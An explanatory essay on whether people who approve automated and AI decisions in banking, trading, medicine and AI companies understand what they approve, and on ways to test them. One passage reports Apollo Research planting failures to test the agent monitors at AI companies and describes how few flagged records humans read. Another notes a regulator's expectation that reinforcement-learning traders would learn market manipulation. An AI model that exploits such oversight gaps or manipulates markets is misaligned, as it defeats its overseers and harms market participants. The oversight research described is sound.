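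The guidance added that users may also conclude that a model is safe simply because its results have been favourable. It told banks to seek criticism from people outside the business that uses the model. The trader with the overvalued bonds doesn't want to find the error, so better explanations would do little to help.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with their joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text keeps effective challenge as part of sound practice and still calls for expertise, independence and standing in the bank. It also still says that managers may question a model when its results are unexpected, but it omits the warning that they are less likely to question results that favour them.

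The revised guidance also has less force. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, supervisors will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It covers only some of the software that a trading desk might use. The table applies its definitions to three examples.

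| Software at a bank | Under the April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| A program that routes orders by fixed rules and rests on no financial theory | Not a "model", so not covered |
| A regression or neural network that predicts a share price | Covered |
| An agent built on a language model that proposes or places trades | Not covered, because it is generative or agentic AI |

The supervisors say they left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because it is new and changing rapidly. A bank should use its existing risk management to determine the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

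Even for a model that is covered, reviewers may not need to understand how it reaches each forecast. The guidance says that examining a model's theory may be important in some cases, but that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical in others. It also recommends comparing forecasts with what happened. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before anyone has validated it, provided it gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers suitable controls, such as closer monitoring.

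Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a good way to notice that a model is slowly getting worse, but it would reveal that the model performs poorly in a market panic only after the panic had begun.

When a bank buys a model from a vendor, the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The guidance still advises banks to learn about the model's design and the data behind it, and to keep checking its results.

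In the autumn, OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems left out in April, including those used in market activities. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", citing an executive order of 2 October 2026. The framework advises examiners to focus more on the consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may call for more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

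According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Like the radiologist's signature, the footnote does not show whether the reviewer worked through the reasoning or mainly checked that the text read well.

### What RTS 6 expects staff to know

The European rule, RTS 6, is more specific about who must know what. It requires compliance staff, who check that a firm obeys the law, to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. The firm must also have enough staff with sufficient technical knowledge of its algorithms, trading strategies, testing and monitoring methods, and legal obligations.

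Risk and compliance staff must also know enough about algorithmic trading to do their jobs, and have the skills to follow up on automatic alerts and the authority to challenge traders when something looks wrong. American supervisors ask for similar competence and influence.

The AFM suggests that a general understanding of an algorithm that uses machine learning might involve compliance staff knowing the basics, including how the risks of a neural network differ from those of a simple linear regression. They should also understand how it affects their work if nobody can explain a model's behaviour. This requires much less knowledge than rederiving the model's forecasts, but it might be enough for them to ask whether the firm tested the model under the right market conditions.

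After leaving the EU, Britain kept RTS 6, a rule made under the MiFID II directive. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an interview study, reports that supervisors lack the resources to examine every firm's algorithms fully, so they rely on each firm's managers and compliance staff. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, has added guidance encouraging firms to keep an inventory of their algorithms and the controls on each.

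The requirement for continuous contact lets a compliance officer who knows little about programming learn a lot from the developer who wrote the algorithm, but it does not provide an independent check. If the officer asks whether the algorithm could ever flood the market with orders and the developer says no, the officer has learned only what the developer believes. The officer still needs some way to test that answer.

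### Dutch firms that judged algorithms by their orders

In 2022 the AFM surveyed and interviewed a sample of Dutch firms that trade at high speed with their own money. It found that 80–100% of their algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine learning component. The AFM describes the sample only as "several" firms and says its findings do not represent high-speed trading in general.

AFM found that a firm might say it didn't use machine learning in its trading, but say it did when asked whether its algorithms used the output of a machine learning model to set a price or estimate volatility. A survey asking firms how well they understand their AI could have the same problem, since some might not count these models as AI.

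Almost all the models were trained to predict prices from past examples. They tended to use hundreds or even thousands of inputs, many of them versions or combinations of the same few. One common input was the imbalance in the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell. A model might use the imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds, and combine each with the recent price trend.

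Most firms were not very worried about the possibility that they could not explain such a model. They argued for judging an algorithm by the orders it sends, however it arrives at them. This argument has considerable merit. A firm whose algorithm predicts prices a second ahead can check thousands of predictions a day, each almost immediately, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn about a missed cancer.

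The AFM objected that if an algorithm seems to have disrupted a market, the firm has to explain the algorithm's behaviour so that others can judge whether the trading was legitimate. It also noted that a person might be unable to tell from a complex model how it would trade in a given situation. The firm would then have to run the model to find out, and could still miss a situation it had not thought to test.

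A reviewer who watches only the orders could easily miss manipulation. In spoofing, a trader misleads others by placing orders they intend to cancel. If a spoofer places several large orders to buy a share, demand looks strong in the order book. A model that relies on the imbalance between buy and sell orders then predicts a price rise, and the algorithm buys. The spoofer sells to it and cancels the false orders.

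The algorithm has worked as its designers intended, and its record shows ordinary purchases that turned out slightly badly. A reviewer who knew how much the forecast depended on the order book would have reason to suspect manipulation. According to AFM, the effect is harder to see when the same input appears in ten different combinations, so the deception could last longer.

The firms also updated their models regularly, which can change how an algorithm trades even when its instructions for buying and selling stay the same. A reviewer's approval may therefore no longer apply to the algorithm in use once the firm retrains its model. RTS 6 requires a review of material changes, but AFM did not settle when an updated algorithm becomes a new one.

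None of the firms used reinforcement learning in 2022, although most thought it might become promising. The AFM thought such algorithms would probably learn to manipulate markets if that was profitable. It also warned that its findings could soon be out of date, and they are now about four years old.

### British compliance staff who could not read code

*Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts* is based on interviews with 19 people in the spring and summer of 2021: 13 senior staff at investment firms, three regulators, two specialists in monitoring trades for misconduct, and one person who advised firms on their controls. The interviewees generally understood what RTS 6 required, but some lacked knowledge of the algorithms, code and strategies it governs.

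A senior compliance professional said very few people outside the trading desk and the developers could explain "in basic terms what each algo did". An interviewee who had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of their career said, "I can't read code." Another doubted that compliance staff would catch what an algorithm could do, because most had no background in algorithmic trading and would rely on what the programmer told them.

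Several firms had set up the inventories that the FCA recommends. These helped only partly, because even plain-language entries took some knowledge to follow, and one interviewee thought people sometimes took them for granted.

One interviewee thought that misconduct by an algorithm would most likely arise because its developers did not know what market abuse could look like. Firms had traditionally aimed their market abuse training at traders. So a developer may understand every line of code, and a compliance officer may know exactly what the law forbids, but neither may be able to work out alone whether the algorithm is safe to use. They could do it together if each knew enough to ask the other the right questions.

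One compliance professional had tried to solve this by recruiting monitors from the trading and programming floors. He also wanted regulators to introduce examinations in algorithmic trading. At the time, the FCA required examinations for some work with retail clients, such as giving investment advice, but not for wholesale trading.

Compliance staff faced resistance as well as a lack of knowledge. One interviewee said that traders "would pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people", and a senior manager questioned how closely surveillance staff should be involved in trading. RTS 6 gives compliance staff the authority to challenge traders, but that authority is hard to use when the traders know more and don't want to be questioned.

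Firms differed widely in how much effort they made. Several rigorously checked an algorithm's strategy, the client's aims and the possible effect on the market before approving it. They also examined changes that seemed minor, because these could alter how a trader used the algorithm. At another firm, managers hired consultants about a month before the rules took effect and asked them to do the minimum. One firm had slowed some of its algorithms to avoid the stricter requirements, a change that may also have made them easier to supervise.

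Some surveillance specialists preferred to examine trades the next day instead of in real time. An analyst who suspects that someone has pushed up a price can then look at what happened before and after. The extra time probably helps analysts understand a trade, but by then it is too late to stop it.

The interviewees could not recall any significant misconduct problem caused by someone approving an algorithm badly. The study partly supports both those who credit good controls for this and those who suspect luck. Interviewees also had little to say about price ranges and order limits, possibly because firms had set them so loosely that they rarely stopped anything. A regulator who had recently left the FCA expected the agency to return to the subject only after another crash or similar incident.

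The interviews may overstate how much people in the industry know. The author recruited participants through professional contacts, choosing people for their knowledge of algorithmic trading and its rules, and some who declined said they did not know enough. Nobody tested what the participants knew. A compliance officer who admits to being unable to read code is probably telling the truth, but if a firm calls its own checks exacting, an outsider cannot tell how many faults they catch.

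Research and consultations elsewhere found similar weaknesses. Coombs (2016), whose work the study summarises, held 15 individual and group interviews about a German law that inspired much of RTS 6. Some small firms were openly breaking the law because they did not understand algorithms that other companies had written for them. In 2021, many firms responding to a consultation by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, complained that a lack of guidance made their annual self-assessments inconsistent and of doubtful use to supervisors. Most also wanted more realistic tests of how algorithms behave, and some wanted a team independent of the developers to run them.

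What inspectors look for affects what firms prepare. A consultant interviewed for the British study said the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid more attention than the FCA to how algorithms might interact harmfully. British reviews concentrated more on process, such as whether someone had signed off an algorithm properly. A firm with complete records could do well in such an inspection even if its reviewers understood very little.

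### Knight Capital and other failures

The Senior Supervisors Group lists three events that show how fast trouble can spread. In the Flash Crash of 2010, an algorithm executing a large order behaved unexpectedly. In 2012, an exchange's system caused problems on the day Facebook went public. The same year, an order-routing system malfunctioned at the trading firm Knight Capital. Regulators later took enforcement action over both 2012 events, citing insufficient testing.

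None of these cases involved a person accepting an AI's recommendation. Knight's failure still shows that being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision does not protect against errors in carrying it out. An order router acts after the decision to trade, so a reviewer could understand a strategy thoroughly and approve it for good reasons, and the router could then send orders unrelated to it. Similarly, a doctor might correctly approve a dose that faulty software then transmits to the pharmacy as a different one.

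Supervisors who looked only at models might also miss such a fault. A bank's router that followed fixed rules would probably not count as a model under the 2026 American guidance, so the bank would need to test it under its other controls.

People in charge also need to see the problem in time. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that a firm could build up a large position during the day before its end-of-day risk checks took effect. Senior risk officers might not see that a desk had broken its limits. In the example of the algorithm spending €1 million a second, a manager who received hourly reports, however expert, might not learn of the fault until it had spent €3.6 billion.

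Senior managers need some of this understanding before anything goes wrong. The group recommended that they know how quickly positions can grow and how each exchange handles exceptional events, such as cancelling mistaken trades. It also said risk managers should be able to delay or refuse trading they think is too risky until senior managers have considered it.

RTS 6 requires firms to have a way to cancel all unexecuted orders, often called a kill switch, and to give compliance staff direct or indirect access to it. Many of the British interviewees said or implied that their firms had one, but the interviews did not cover who could use it. One interviewee said his firm had none because it did not trade on its own account. The study suggests that interviewees may have said little about kill switches because they had never had to use one, even in a test, or because they were concerned about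 their firms' reputations.

Deciding whether to use a kill switch is hard. If the algorithm is faulty, every second of delay may increase the loss. If it is working properly in a turbulent market, stopping it may harm the firm and its clients, and the person who pressed the button will have to justify it. A clinician faces the same trade-off between missed errors and false rejections, but has far more time to think. One British regulator doubted that the FCA would spot trouble quickly enough to operate a kill switch itself.

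Faults do less damage if they are found before an algorithm starts trading. The Senior Supervisors Group advised firms to test each new or updated algorithm in a simulation, then introduce it gradually with limits on prices, positions and the number of markets. It also warned against letting developers test their own code. A developer who has misunderstood what the algorithm should do will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the faulty code will pass.

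Outsiders have sometimes noticed problems that a firm had not dealt with. The British study mentions a firm that changed its algorithm and controls after the FCA's surveillance unit raised concerns. It also reports that the exchange ICE Futures Europe disciplined Allston Capital for failing to prevent disorderly algorithmic trading by its employees. Neither example shows whether the firm's own staff had missed the problem or had seen it and done nothing.

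Near misses might be more informative than losses, because a firm that records only its losses cannot tell how often it has avoided one by luck. The Senior Supervisors Group recommended recording near misses throughout a firm, even when nobody lost money, so that other desks could strengthen their controls. A good record would also show whether a person noticed the fault, an automatic limit stopped it, or the market happened to move the right way.

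### AI agents that trade

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a range of authority that a firm can give an AI agent, from assistance to full autonomy. In trading, an agent might only retrieve market data. With more authority, it could propose trades, submit orders that a person has approved, or trade and adapt its strategy on its own.

If an agent proposes trades slowly enough for a person to consider each one, the approver can look at the evidence and reach a view before or after seeing the proposal, as a doctor can. The experiments with wrong medical advice are then a better guide to what might go wrong, though traders and doctors may respond differently.

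Han is mainly concerned with whether anyone can reconstruct a decision months later. In an experiment with credit data, a routine update to a model changed one applicant's score by just 0.0092, enough to move it across the threshold for a loan. For example, if the threshold was 0.6000 and the old model gave 0.5950, the bank would have refused the loan. If the new model gives 0.6042, an auditor who runs it would see an approval and an explanation of why the applicant qualifies, but would not learn why the bank refused.

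Many firms rent their AI from an outside provider, which can update it without the firm changing anything. Keeping to one version of the model helps, but Han argues that this doesn't preserve everything that affected the decision. An agent may have consulted tools and data that have since changed. To replay a trade, a firm might need the order book from that instant, the agent's instructions and everything its tools returned.

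Han uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the shortfall between the evidence a decision requires and the evidence the firm has kept. Han writes that approval becomes "performative" when an auditor can neither follow an agent's reasoning nor reproduce its decision. The same would be true of a trader's approval if the trader were later asked to justify the order and the firm had kept only the order and the trader's name.

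Reproducing an answer doesn't prove that the decision was sound. In one of Han's studies of credit applications, a system's results were perfectly reproducible even though it could no longer tell the applicants apart. A trading agent that recommended holding every share in every market would also pass a replay test.

To address these problems, Han proposes that firms renew their approval whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, also argue for checks both before and after a trading system goes into use, because they consider existing rules inadequate for AI. Firms that retrain their models as regularly as those AFM surveyed could need a great many reviews. If reviewers lacked the time to do them properly, they would sign more approvals without understanding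 the systems much better.

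## How to measure what reviewers can still do

The override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors, though a firm that wants to know whether its approvers are checking anything will probably look at it first. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20, giving an override rate of 2%, the same as the system's error rate. A reviewer who rejected 20 at random would have the same override rate, but would stop only 0.4 errors on average and reject 19.6 correct recommendations.

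The override rate is more informative when it is far too low. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests comparing it with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing its recommendations, even if the firm's procedures require review.

Firms can also track errors that surface after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI output, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects were found. They would also record how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. These records would show which kinds of error reviewers miss, but only after they have missed them.

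To learn what reviewers can do, testers have to give them cases with known answers, because reviewers can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

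### Four tests with known answers

The most basic test is to give reviewers cases without the machine's answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends using cases that the reviewers have never seen and that independent experts have already judged. This shows how well reviewers would cope if the software failed, which their results with the software running cannot show. In one of the paper's simulations, an organisation stops giving its staff routine practice because its checking software is so good. Staff and software together detect 99.3% of errors, but when the software first fails, the staff detect only 21.5%. An organisation in that position that tested its staff only with the software running would see only the first figure. Both figures come from a mathematical model, not from real staff.

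The cases should also resemble the ones reviewers would face if the software failed. It may fail because the work has changed, and reviewers would then have to handle unfamiliar cases without it.

Testers can plant wrong recommendations among correct ones to see whether reviewers question a wrong answer already on the screen, which unaided cases do not show. They can then measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and the share of correct ones that they reject.

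Another method is judgement before reveal, in which the reviewer records an answer, sees the machine's, and may then revise their own. The first answer measures unaided performance, and the second shows how the advice changed it, as in the Milan study. A hospital can use this method in everyday work without planting errors, although it may wait a long time for the machine to make enough mistakes. Committing to an answer first may also make reviewers less likely to defer to the machine, in which case the results would overstate how well they perform in a workplace where its answer appears at once.

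Testers can measure reasoning by asking reviewers for their reasons and scoring the answers against a key that experts wrote in advance. For a suspicious mammogram, the key might list the irregular shape of the calcium deposits and their absence from the previous film. A radiologist who chose category 4 because the breast tissue was dense would get the category right but receive no credit for the reasons. Reviewers have to write their own reasons before seeing the machine's, because otherwise they could just copy the machine's. Two experts should score each answer separately, and they need some way to give credit for a good reason missing from the key.

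When these tests use stored cases, they leave out part of the job. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) points out that during a live ultrasound scan, the operator chooses which images the AI receives. A test on stored images cannot show whether the operator would have captured the right ones.

### Separating inability from deference

Two reviewers can have the same low catch rate, one mainly because they defer to the AI and the other mainly because they can't judge the cases themselves. Suppose each judges 20 cases unaided and 20 equally difficult cases with wrong advice.

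| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right without advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Right with wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Loss with wrong advice | 40 points | 5 points |

Reviewers A and B each catch 40% of the machine's errors. A got 12 cases wrong with the advice on screen but would probably have got only about four of them wrong alone, so the advice accounts for about eight of the mistakes. B also got 12 wrong but would probably have got about 11 of them wrong without the advice. A different workflow might help A, but B needs teaching.

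The comparison fails if one set of cases is harder. Testers can have half the reviewers do the first set unaided and the second with wrong advice, while the other half do the reverse. Differences in difficulty then average out across the group, though not for any one reviewer. To compare individuals, testers can match cases by how often earlier reviewers got them wrong.

Twenty cases per condition is also too few to draw firm conclusions about one person. The 95% confidence interval for A's loss is roughly 12 to 68 points. For B, it runs from a gain of about 26 points to a loss of about 36, so B may also be deferring a good deal.

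To tell whether a reviewer has lost a skill or never had it, the employer needs a score from before the software arrived. Gan and Gan suggest introducing the software to different teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it. Teams still waiting for the software would show how scores change for other reasons, a comparison that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

### How precise a score is

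If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. An employer that required 70% could not confidently conclude that this reviewer fell short. If the reviewer caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

The catch rate is also easy to raise by rejecting more recommendations. One reviewer might catch 60% of errors and reject 10% of correct recommendations, while another catches 80% and rejects 30%. To compare them, researchers use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which combines the two rates:

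d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28.

| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 60% | 10% | 0.253 − (−1.282) | 1.535 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.842 − (−0.524) | 1.366 |

d′ measures how much more suspicious a reviewer finds wrong recommendations than correct ones, on average. The idea is that every recommendation makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and the reviewer rejects anything above a certain level of suspicion. A reviewer who lowers that level will catch more errors and also reject more correct answers, but their d′ will stay the same. Someone who rejects at random has a d′ of zero.

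By this measure, the reviewer with the lower catch rate is better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. If that reviewer objected more readily, rejecting 30% of correct recommendations, they should catch about 84% of errors, compared with the other reviewer's 80%.

That is a small advantage, and a test would need more than 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct recommendations per reviewer to establish it. Gan and Gan calculate that for a reviewer who catches 50% of errors and falsely rejects 5% of correct recommendations, a test with 100 of each estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of correct recommendations to 400 reduces this to 0.16. Correct recommendations are usually plentiful, so adding more of them is an easy way to improve a test.

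The reviewer with the higher d′ is not necessarily the one a hospital should prefer, given how readily each reviewer now objects. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer with the higher d′ misses eight errors and rejects 98 correct recommendations. The other misses four errors but rejects 294 correct ones. If a missed error could kill someone and a false rejection only leads to a second opinion, the hospital might well choose the second reviewer, or ask the first to object more readily.

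Gan and Gan also use d′ to check whether reviewers add anything to the software. If reviewers and software use independent evidence, the square of their combined d′ should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d′ scores. In one of their examples, reviewers score 1.645 alone and the software scores 2.5. The squares, 2.71 and 6.25, sum to 8.96, so the combined score should be about 2.99. A combined score of only 2.5 would mean the reviewers had added nothing, as would happen if they copied the software. A score below 2.99 can also mean that reviewers and software use the same evidence, or that the software shows only "pass" or "fail" without a confidence level.

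Gradual loss of skill is harder to measure. In the same example, the squared score of staff who stop practising falls by about 0.37 in one period, but a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct recommendations has a standard error of about 0.8 on that scale. A single retest would probably miss the decline. To detect it, an employer would have to use more cases, wait longer between tests or combine the results of several people.

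### Planting realistic errors

People who plant errors to test reviewers may choose ones that are easier to spot than the machine's own. Ghanem proposes checking for this by dividing the miss rate for the machine's real errors by the miss rate for planted ones. If a reviewer misses 60% of the real errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the test overstates the reviewer's ability. Ghanem developed the measure mainly for AI systems that check other AI systems. He predicts that the ratio for human reviewers will be higher when they see the machine's verdict before forming their own, but he has not tested this.

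Testers can avoid much of this problem by reusing mistakes the machine has made, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms, but they can only reuse mistakes that somebody found. Gan and Gan caution that a test only measures whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that testers plant. For example, a reviewer who reliably notices wrong doses may still overlook a missing allergy.

The test's error rate should be realistic too. People detect fewer problems when problems are rare, partly because they become less inclined to report them. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a realistic test with 20 errors needs 1,000 recommendations, or 20 working days for someone who reviews 50 a day. Testers could finish sooner by making a third of the recommendations wrong, but reviewers would then have more reason than usual to be suspicious.

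Planting a few errors in ordinary work is a reasonable compromise. A reviewer who handles 200 recommendations a week, with one planted error per hundred, would see 20 of them in ten weeks. Testers would also need experts to check any other recommendations the reviewer rejected, since some of those may be real errors.

### Airport screeners and their imaginary guns

Airports have tested people this way for years. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener responds and gets feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get because real weapons are uncommon. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum have to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work.

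*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined whether the projected threat images look real. Screeners at one European airport had caught 88% of them on average. When 51 professional screeners there reviewed 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

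Screeners could learn from flaws like these to look for bad editing instead of weapons, and a high score would then overstate their ability to find a real bomb. The study did not test whether this happens. The raters knew that every image contained an added weapon and had time to study it, so screeners at work may notice fewer flaws. The problem also seems avoidable, since the raters found flaws or unlikely scenes in 65% of images where the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was in a bag.

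The long record of tests also helps match cases by difficulty. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated how often the airport's screeners had missed each weapon image over a year, with each image shown about 376 times on average. A hospital that kept similar records for its planted cases could give two reviewers different cases of about equal difficulty.

Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo, reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review agents at the leading AI companies. Anthropic has said that it did not run extensive evaluations of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

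Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that get past both the monitors and the people. This count depends on how many flaws reach reviewers as well as how skilled the reviewers are. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, people open 10% of the flagged records, and they recognise 80% of the flaws they see. These reviewers are fairly skilled, but they catch only 7.2% of all the planted flaws (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8). At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people read about 50, which other software has selected and summarised. A company would therefore need to measure both individual skill and the flaws that get through the whole process, since better training would do little for flaws that reviewers never see.

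For major decisions, such as whether to release a model, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and reporting how many the people responsible override. They add that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients and markets

A screener who misses a fake image of a gun puts nobody in danger, because there is no gun in the bag, but a doctor who approves a planted overdose could kill someone if the order reached the pharmacy.

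The safest approach is to put entire fictitious or closed cases into the reviewer's queue. Pistillo and colleagues report that clinical laboratories in the United States must do something similar, processing samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. A mistake on a test sample doesn't give any patient a wrong result.

If the test has to use a live case, the software should hold the reviewer's approval and restore the correct recommendation before anyone acts on it. If that fails, the system should block the order. A planted error should never delay urgent treatment, which rules out live tests in much of emergency medicine.

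A trading firm could ask a reviewer to approve a faulty algorithm that connects only to a simulated exchange. For code, someone outside the team could keep a list of planted defects, and the merge system could block any change that contains one. Developers would also have to keep planted recommendations out of the data they use to retrain the AI, or it might learn the planted errors.

### Comprehension audits

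Planted errors suit jobs with many similar cases. They are less suitable for a large project that a team approves once, such as a new method for training an AI model. In that case, an outsider can question the team about the project. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits of this kind at the leading AI companies. A team could continue its work only if it showed the minimum understanding that Lin and colleagues call for.

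For each audit, the auditors would select one contribution of any size, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. It might combine the work of hundreds of AI agents. The people who directed the work and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it, however much AI had done. Auditors would choose some contributions because they were important or seemed, from the records, to have had little human review. They would choose others at random so that the company could track trends.

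The auditors would study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They would then call a meeting, to be held too soon for the team to catch up on work it had never understood. Bodkin and colleagues do not say how many days the team would have. If the meeting did not take place in time, the contribution would go on hold until it did.

The meeting would resemble an oral examination and last perhaps 90 minutes. Team members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would have to disclose anything they learned only after the work was finished, because the auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved it. The required depth depends on the subject.

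| Depth required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why the AI model itself behaves as it does, where the team need know no more than the rest of the industry |

At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. This is realistic for a large project, though each person may know one part while nobody knows how the parts affect each other. The rubric partly covers this risk with a question about how the components work together.

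Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the design well and gives a good reason for ranking versions by a single combined score. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the leader says the software leaves that run out. The auditor asks to see where it does this, and a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every change to the code.

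In their other fictional case, an engineer repeats a test that gave an odd result, gets a normal one and reports it without finding the cause. The engineer's grounds for dismissing the first result turn out to be weak. The team still passes, because the engineer can say what happened, what might explain it and what remains unknown. A team can pass despite being wrong because the auditors grade understanding and address errors of scientific judgement in their recommendations.

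The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a less important gap. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would normally stay in place during the appeal.

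### How many audits are enough

If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that one chosen at random passes is 1 − f. The chance that all n pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99.2%, chance of finding at least one failure. With 16 audits, the chance is just under 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other failure rates.

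| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company could manage 17 audits in a quarter, but they would give only a rough idea of how common failures are. Even if all 17 teams passed, as many as 16% of contributions could fail, at 95% confidence. The calculation also holds only if the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70%, the company would need 24 audits for the same 99% chance. It would also need more audits if one team had produced several of the contributions, since those contributions would probably pass or fail together.

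No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the rubric is clear but wouldn't show that it measures understanding. If the auditors found few gaps, the company could not tell whether its staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. Planting errors in the same contributions would help, because if the audit measures understanding, teams that pass should catch more of the errors than teams that fail.

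### The Personal Understanding Statement

An executive deciding whether to use an AI system usually relies on a safety case, a written argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough. A safety case used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but AI can now write a convincing one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the executive also write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim, with evidence, to understand enough to make this particular decision.

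The statement covers four objects:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice to frame the decision in this way and not another

The last of these is a pass-or-fail requirement, because an executive might understand everything about whether an AI coding tool is safe without having considered whether training the programmers would solve the same problem.

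For each object, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain it in their own words, predict the effect of a change, challenge the argument, and revise it when something proves false. Nobody can do all this for every technical detail, so the decision-maker may rely on an expert for some parts, but must say so, know what role each part plays, and justify the trust. They also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or postpone the decision.

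Barrett and colleagues devised tests for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. To test whether a decision-maker can challenge what they are told, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis of the system. The decision-maker does not know how many there are and must find and explain them all to pass. Well-argued false alarms do not count against them.

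A pass on this test would be stronger evidence than a failure. Someone who catches 70% of such errors would find all three only about 34% of the time (0.7³), so many competent people would fail. The test also needs a limit on how many false alarms it allows, or a person could pass by objecting to nearly everything.

In a prediction test, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the system, such as halving the number of people who oversee the agent. Before seeing the answers, the decision-maker writes down how each change would affect the risks, and must get at least five right or reason well about them. The test is hard to pass by memorising the safety case.

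Other tests are weaker. Decision-makers would grade some of their own answers, and the team had not yet devised a test for one of the 20 combinations of object and capability. Nobody has taken any of the tests. The evidence in favour is that writing the statements made the team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped build the safety case.

### Objections to testing by questions

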